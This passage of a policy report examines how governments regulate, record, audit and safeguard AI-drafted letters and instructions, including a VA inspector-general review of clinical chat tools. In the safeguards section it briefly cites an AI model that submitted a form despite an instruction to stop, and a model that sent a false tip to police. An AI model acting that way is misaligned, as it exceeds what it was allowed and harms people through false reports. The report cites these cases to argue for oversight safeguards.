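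Subordinates may also have to work out what an instruction means after it is announced. Schemmel (2026), in *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*, reports on internal emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct some of Biden's clemency grants, which had bypassed the office that normally examines them. The emails are evidence of a poor process, but they do not prove that Biden made no decision.

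### Proving that an instruction is genuine

A *digital signature* can help a recipient authenticate an instruction. The sender's software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the exact text and signs it with a secret key. The recipient's software uses a matching public key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one word of the text since it was signed, or if a hoaxer signed it without the secret key.

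A digital signature would not have helped the 400 families. The deputy director's email came from her account and nobody changed it after she approved it, so the instruction to pause payments would have passed the signature check. Like an autopen signature, a genuine digital signature does not prove that its owner decided on the contents. If an agent could use the deputy director's key without asking her, the signature would not even show that a person had released the email.

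The department could apply the 1926 advice about commissions and attach a record of the decision to each instruction. The private secretary would have to copy the minister's words into that record himself before opening the drafting tool, because a record the tool filled in from its own draft would repeat any mistake in the draft. The team leader would then see "Agree to review. Report back in March" next to an instruction to pause payments, and could quickly spot the mismatch.

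## Rules for review and record-keeping, and audits of whether they are followed

None of the main rules on government use of AI requires an office to send each instruction with a record of the decision behind it. Britain, Canada, the United States, the European Union and Australia all have rules that can apply to drafting tools, but their strictest requirements mostly cover software that makes or shapes decisions.

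### What the rules require of a drafting tool

The Government Digital Service published the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* in February 2025, covering all uses of AI in departments, including drafting. Under the playbook, departments should keep meaningful human control at the right stages, and a person should validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. The playbook does not specify who should read a routine letter or what that person should compare it with. Staff should label replies that a chatbot sends automatically, but there is no similar requirement for letters that an official has approved. The playbook is guidance and carries no penalties, although someone harmed by a letter may have a claim or complaint under other laws.

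Canada's guidance comes closer to recommending a label on ordinary letters. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, first published in 2023, lists writing emails and documents as likely uses. Under the guide, whoever uses the tool is responsible for the accuracy and legality of the result and should identify content that AI produced. The guide has no penalties of its own either. A stricter Canadian directive applies to software that makes or supports administrative decisions, but probably not to a tool that only words the letter.

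The US rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The strictest safeguards apply only to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect. According to VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that does not meet these requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

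A tool that drafts thank-you letters clearly isn't high-impact. In the invented example of the hardship grant, though, a tool that drafts instructions to staff added a sentence, and that sentence was the only reason payments to the 400 families stopped. An agency would probably still say that such a tool isn't high-impact, because an official is supposed to make the decision and the tool only writes it down.

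Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it did so. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not change that date. The duty would cover an online notice about school funding but not a letter to one head teacher, because the letter is not published.

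Even a published text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption makes sense because readers would soon ignore labels if every text that AI had touched carried one, and because editorial responsibility gives them someone to hold to account. However, the Act does not define how careful the review must be. A whole ministry can hold editorial responsibility, so no individual has to sign anything. If an EU ministry had published South Africa's draft AI policy, it could probably have claimed the exemption, because officials had reviewed the document, even though they missed the false references.

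In December 2025, the first draft of an EU code of practice on labelling proposed that organisations using the exemption should record who was responsible for the text and when they approved it. An auditor could use this record to confirm that a review took place, but not that it was thorough. Fines for breaking the labelling duty can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies.

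From 10 December 2026, Australia will require government agencies and most larger companies to describe some of their automated decisions about individuals in their privacy policies. *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), a consultation paper by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, sets out the legal test. The organisation must have set up software that makes a decision or does something "substantially and directly related" to it. The decision must also be able to significantly affect someone's rights or interests, and the software must use that person's personal information.

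Whether the duty covers drafting depends on how much the decision rests on the draft. The OAIC treats a spreadsheet as substantially related to a decision when it scores callers to a domestic violence hotline so that staff can decide whom to help first, but not when it only works out a person's age from a date of birth. By the same reasoning, the duty probably covers a tool that summarises a claimant's file and suggests an answer, but probably not one that turns a finished decision into polite English. The OAIC also gives the example of an employer that lets managers use a chat tool to draft the performance assessments that determine promotions, where the drafted text largely settles the outcome.

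The OAIC announced the final guidance on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). Under that guidance, human review alone does not exempt a decision from the transparency duty, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026). Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026) adds that the duty generally covers generative AI used in significant decisions unless people exercise extensive oversight and control. An agency therefore has to judge how extensive its oversight is. Two of the factors, which few offices have measured, are how heavily staff rely on the output and how likely they are to override it.

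| Rules | Is drafting covered? | Who must review? | What must the office disclose? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Playbook | Yes | A person, for high-risk decisions | Automated replies, and public records of some tools | No penalty of its own |
| Canada's guide | Yes | The person using the tool | Content that AI produced | No penalty of its own |
| US M-25-21 | Strictest rules only for high-impact uses | Trained staff, for high-impact uses | A yearly inventory of AI uses | The agency stops the use or gets a waiver |
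| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Only published text on matters of public interest | Nobody, but review can remove the need for a label | That AI generated or altered the text | Fines, which may not apply to public bodies |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Only if the output is a key factor in a significant decision | Nobody | Kinds of decision and personal information, in the privacy policy | Possible civil penalties |

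Human review can end the duty to disclose in the EU, but usually not in Australia. The Australian approach fits the experiments on reviewers better, since doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages left most of the planted errors in place. But it gives the person affected very little, and the OAIC acknowledges that the duty doesn't require individual notice or include a right to contest a decision. Pintarich would have learned nothing from a privacy policy about the sentence on interest in his letter. Western Australia has a stronger law, in force since 1 July 2026. Public bodies there must notify people when they use automation for significant decisions about them, explain on request how they used it, and let them ask for a human to intervene.

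### How recipients react to a label

In research by the OAIC, 89% of Australians said they should have a right to know when an automated decision that could affect them uses their personal information. People may also want to know when AI has drafted a letter to them, but think less of the letter once they are told.

Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch tested AI-written replies from legislators to constituents in *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?* (2023). Constituents could respond well to replies that a model wrote under human oversight, and preferred them to the generic automatic replies that many legislators send. Poor AI replies damaged confidence in the legislator. Current models are much stronger than those tested, so bad replies are probably less common, but an office that sends one could still lose trust.

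Other experiments have found that disclosing the use of AI can lower trust and satisfaction. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that he or she had used AI. Gentler wording, such as adding that a person had revised the text, did not remove the effect. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025) reports a survey experiment at Duke University's health system in which respondents slightly preferred AI-drafted replies to human ones but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI had written them.

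A label's effect may also depend on how many other texts have one. For *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), Jakesch, French and colleagues showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts. Participants trusted the hosts about equally whether they thought people or AI had written all the profiles. In a mixed set, they trusted hosts less if they believed AI had written the profile. If the same applies to government mail, the first departments to label their letters will lose the most trust.

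These experiments measured trust and satisfaction, but did not test whether a label helps readers notice a wrong instruction. A head teacher who reads "AI helped to draft this letter" does not learn that the model changed "may" to "must". The label might also make her doubt a correct letter, and she could miss a deadline it warned her about. The letter would help her more if it named the policy behind the instruction and gave a phone number for someone who could confirm it.

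Labels may be more useful inside the office. In the Australian Copilot trial, most managers surveyed could not confidently tell which work came from the software. If drafts were labelled, a reviewer would know to look for the mistakes that models tend to make. The office could then remove the label before sending the letter without misleading the reviewer.

### Which prompts and drafts an office must keep

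After a faulty letter has gone out, the office needs the earlier versions to find out whether a model, a drafter or a manager introduced the mistake. In the United States, federal records law determines which of these versions an agency must keep. The National Archives' *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers* (21 August 2026) introduced new guidance on how that law applies to AI. Many people will need this guidance, since *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) cites an official's figure of more than 3.4 million AI users across the government in May.

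Under the US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI material is a federal record depends on what staff do with it, for example whether they rely on it in a decision, share it with colleagues or store it in an agency system for official business. Using an AI tool does not in itself create a record, and material that an employee keeps only for "personal convenience" is probably not one. In the guidance's example, an employee asks an AI tool some early questions for a white paper and leaves its history switched on in case she needs to look back. She then changes topic and never uses or shares the answers, so the agency does not have to keep them.

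Suppose the false order to pause payments had come from a US agency. The drafter asked a tool to write the instruction, then sent the draft to a policy manager. Because he circulated the draft, it was probably a record. But it was probably also an *intermediary record*, which staff use to create a later record and an agency may destroy as soon as the later record exists. The prompt would count as a record if the agency had saved it in its own system and used it for official business, but not necessarily if it stayed on the supplier's platform. The finished email would fall under the normal retention rules for emails. An investigator might therefore find the email but no trace of how the order to pause payments got into it.

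Agencies can keep more than this. The same law requires them to document how they reach decisions and to protect the rights of people affected, and the National Archives lets each agency decide which records its work requires. It suggests, for example, that an agency may want to keep the prompts staff use to search for documents after a freedom-of-information request, in case it has to explain the search in court. The same reasoning would support keeping the prompts and drafts behind any letter that orders or promises something.

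Offices have good reasons not to keep every prompt and draft. Most prompts are trivial, some contain sensitive personal details, and staff might turn to unapproved tools if they thought the office stored every question. Offices have never kept every rough note on paper either. But the person who wrote a rough note can usually explain it later, whereas a model can't reliably explain its draft, so an office that deletes the draft may lose the only evidence of where a sentence came from.

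Logs of AI use pose a similar problem. Under the guidance, an agency's log of what its employees did in an AI system does not become a record just because the agency keeps it. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. The log may be gone by then, since a recipient can take months to discover an error. The Crown Prosecution Service's tool deletes its working data once a letter is final, which leaves investigators even less to examine.

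Freedom-of-information laws can also cover conversations with AI. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published some of Peter Kyle's exchanges with ChatGPT, which his department had released under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. The department released only exchanges from his work as a minister.

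Kyle's questions were closer to background research than to drafting. Later that year, the broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX used Washington state's public-records law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. The logs showed staff using the tool to write emails to residents and letters for mayors.

Other requesters may be less successful than *New Scientist*, because one department's release does not bind another. A British department can refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, equivalent to 24 hours of work under the rules. It could easily find the prompts behind a particular letter if it stored them together, but not if they were in an official's personal account. The law also covers only information the department still holds. It is a crime to delete a draft to avoid releasing it after someone has asked for it, but not to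 delete it earlier under a routine policy.

### Chat tools in American veterans' hospitals

The most useful audit so far concerns medical notes rather than letters. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets staff use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with patients' information. Its inspector general began a review in October 2025, warned of a possible risk to patients in January 2026 (VA OIG, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and published the full report on 11 June.

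Two employees had built an app for colleagues to share prompts for these tools. The inspectors looked at all 135 prompts in it and classed 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising information. This is good evidence that staff were using general tools to write medical records, but it doesn't show how often. The app held only the prompts that staff chose to share, and the VA had no way to measure how widely they used the tools for clinical work.

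The VA was also piloting a specialised tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which drafts a note from the audio of a patient's visit. The VA classed the scribe as high-impact and applied the corresponding safeguards, including testing before use. It did not apply those safeguards to the chat tools, which it had not classed as high-impact, even when staff used them for much the same work.

VA leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool produces new text that can end up in a patient's record. A correspondence office could have a similar gap if it carefully tested the drafting tool it bought for ministers' letters while another team wrote its letters in a general assistant that nobody had tested for that purpose.

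The inspectors also looked for reports of harm. A search of the VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, found no mention of AI. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because the system had no category for AI and the VA could not identify which notes AI had helped write. Staff who reported a wrong diagnosis might not have known that a chat tool had written the note it was based on.

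The report gives no error rate for VA notes because the inspectors relied on documents and interviews. It cites a study in which an AI system that drafted clinical notes had a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The system omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of these omissions were serious. By those figures, serious omissions (about 0.6%) were nearly as common as serious hallucinations (about 0.7%). A reviewer who only reads the draft for false statements would miss many of the serious errors.

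One VA leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to reduce bureaucratic oversight and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This fits the part of M-25-21 that tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI, but the memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk. In practice, the lowest level was the doctor or nurse using the tool, who can check a note against what they remember of a visit but cannot see whether the same prompt is causing errors in other hospitals.

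The VA's health service accepted two of the inspectors' recommendations and agreed in principle with the third. It plans to define acceptable clinical uses, consider whether the chat tools need the scribe's safeguards, and add AI to its safety reporting. It aims to finish all three by April 2027, two years after the Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-21. Until then, some of the tools' users may have little more than general training to rely on.

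The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to review interview transcripts and other evidence, and they disclosed this in the report along with their precautions. Colleagues reviewed the prompts in advance, and the team compared the output with the original material before taking responsibility for the text. Few of the government drafting tools described earlier have such a clear public account of what reviewers checked the output against.

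### Audits of what governments disclose

Other audits have checked whether public bodies disclose their use of AI. Of the 23 agencies that the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) reviewed in October 2025, only four disclosed that they automated decisions. Outside sources suggested that another two probably automated decisions, and the OAIC could not tell whether the other 17 did.

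Britain has had similar trouble with its public records of algorithmic tools. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, although central departments were by then required to publish them.

Australia's new duty has stronger enforcement. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) warns that breaches may lead to civil penalties. The consultant Neely (2026), in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*, says that leaving required content out of a privacy policy can bring a penalty of up to A$66,000, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. He adds that the OAIC's first sweep of about 60 organisations' policies found that a significant proportion broke the rules, although the regulator has not published detailed results. The sweep covered businesses such as pharmacies and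 car-rental firms, so it is weak evidence about government agencies.

A department could pass all of these checks and still send faulty letters. A regulator can quickly see whether a policy mentions AI, but to find a "must" that shouldn't be there, it has to compare the letter with the decision it was meant to communicate.

### Safeguards from drafting to recall

Some safeguards that could prevent or limit unintended directives are already in official rules, while others have only been proposed. The estimates below assume a department that sends 800 AI-drafted letters a month.

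Software without access to the mail system cannot send a letter that nobody has approved. The Department for Education's tool works this way: staff copy each draft into an email themselves. OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security advice for software developers, recommends giving AI agents only the permissions they need and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. Copying takes staff a few seconds per letter and creates a new risk that someone pastes in the wrong text. An office can avoid that risk with a mail system that sends only the exact version a named person approved. The best evidence for a technical block is Anthropic's test in which a model submitted a form despite an instruction to stop before submitting it.

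Showing the approved passage beside each sentence helps a reviewer catch a changed verb or a missing exception. None of the five sets of rules requires this, although in Australia, whether the disclosure duty applies depends partly on what information the human decision-maker has about how the software reached its output. A tool that retrieves passages already has the text, so displaying it should take little extra work, but the reviewer needs time to read it and check that it supports the sentence. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, even though the tools drew on real legal documents. Some answers cited a genuine source that did not support the claim. The test used tools from 2024, and newer ones may do better. A passage can also support the sentence but come from a policy that has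 since changed, so each passage should show its date.

**Separate confirmation of orders, sums and dates.** Before seeing the draft, an official writes down what the letter should tell the recipient to do, the sum involved and the deadline. Software then compares this with the draft and holds the letter if they differ. None of the five sets of rules requires this, and the New Zealand checklist omits commitments. This check could have caught the mismatch between the two payment figures in Pintarich's case. If no one has made a decision, the official will also realise that she needs to ask for one, because she will have nothing to write down. At two minutes a letter, the check would take about 27 hours a month, or much less if the office used it only for letters that contain an order, promise or payment.

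No one seems to have tested this on government letters, but hospitals have tried something similar. In a study of eight hospitals around the world, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after staff began confirming key facts aloud from a checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths across 101 hospitals in Ontario after the province made surgical checklists compulsory. One possible reason is that some staff ticked the boxes without making the checks. An office that automates the comparison avoids part of that problem, but only if officials record the decision themselves instead of copying it from the draft.

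**Named sign-off.** Templer and Jackson recommend mandatory sign-off for every AI-drafted ministerial letter, while the EU exemption is satisfied if an organisation takes responsibility. Sign-off is meant to stop a text from going out unread because everyone assumes that somebody else has read it. Recording a name takes almost no effort, while a proper reading takes perhaps ten minutes, and Davey's evidence about his nightly pile of letters suggests that a name alone guarantees little. But people take more care if they expect to answer for the result. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when held accountable for accuracy or overall performance. A signatory is therefore more likely to read a letter carefully if someone may later ask her to explain it, which can only happen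 if the office keeps the evidence.

**Storing versions** means keeping the full audit trail, including the sources that the tool retrieved. The VA OIG criticised the VA for having no way to trace AI-written notes, but US records guidance lets agencies destroy many intermediate drafts. At five kilobytes of text per version, five versions of 800 letters a month would take up about a quarter of a gigabyte a year, which costs little to store. Protecting the personal information in them and searching them for freedom-of-information requests would cost more. Anthropic found its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police only because it had kept the transcript. When a letter turns out to be faulty, stored versions can help an office find others with the same fault, but they do not stop the first one.

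M-25-21 requires continuing monitoring of high-impact AI, and the UK playbook recommends regular checks of tools in use, but neither specifies how many letters an office should reread. In the earlier invented example, 16 of 800 letters went out with a material error. An auditor who read 50 letters at random and never overlooked an error would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Reading 150 letters would raise the chance above 95% and, at ten minutes each, take 25 hours. Finding no errors in a small sample is therefore only weak evidence that few letters contain them. The office could make better use of the same hours by sampling more of the letters that contain orders or promises.

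The US federal government already requires each state to reinvestigate a random sample of several hundred unemployment benefit payments a year, and the results are used to publish estimates of how much is paid wrongly. The programme shows that routine sampling is practical and can reveal errors that nobody has complained about. But measuring errors is not enough to remove them, and states have continued to report substantial overpayments for years.

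An office needs a recall procedure so that, when the other safeguards fail, it can reach recipients before they act. None of the five sets of rules requires a recall plan for ordinary letters, although M-25-21 requires remedies or appeals for high-impact AI. If a letter goes to the wrong person and reveals private information, European data protection law generally gives the office 72 hours to tell the regulator. The same limit would be sensible for contacting people about a false order. The CDC withdrew its mistaken layoff notices well within that time, while South Africa took several weeks to issue the official notice cancelling its draft AI policy.

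A correction should quote the wrong sentence, give the right one and ask whether the recipient has already acted on the wrong one. In urgent cases, someone should phone the recipient. Staff need authority to reimburse small losses quickly, such as the head teacher's storage bill. Otherwise she will have to make a claim against the department to recover a few hundred pounds. An office can practise without alarming anyone by picking 20 old letters and timing how long it takes to find the recipients, the decision behind each letter and any other letters with the same wording.
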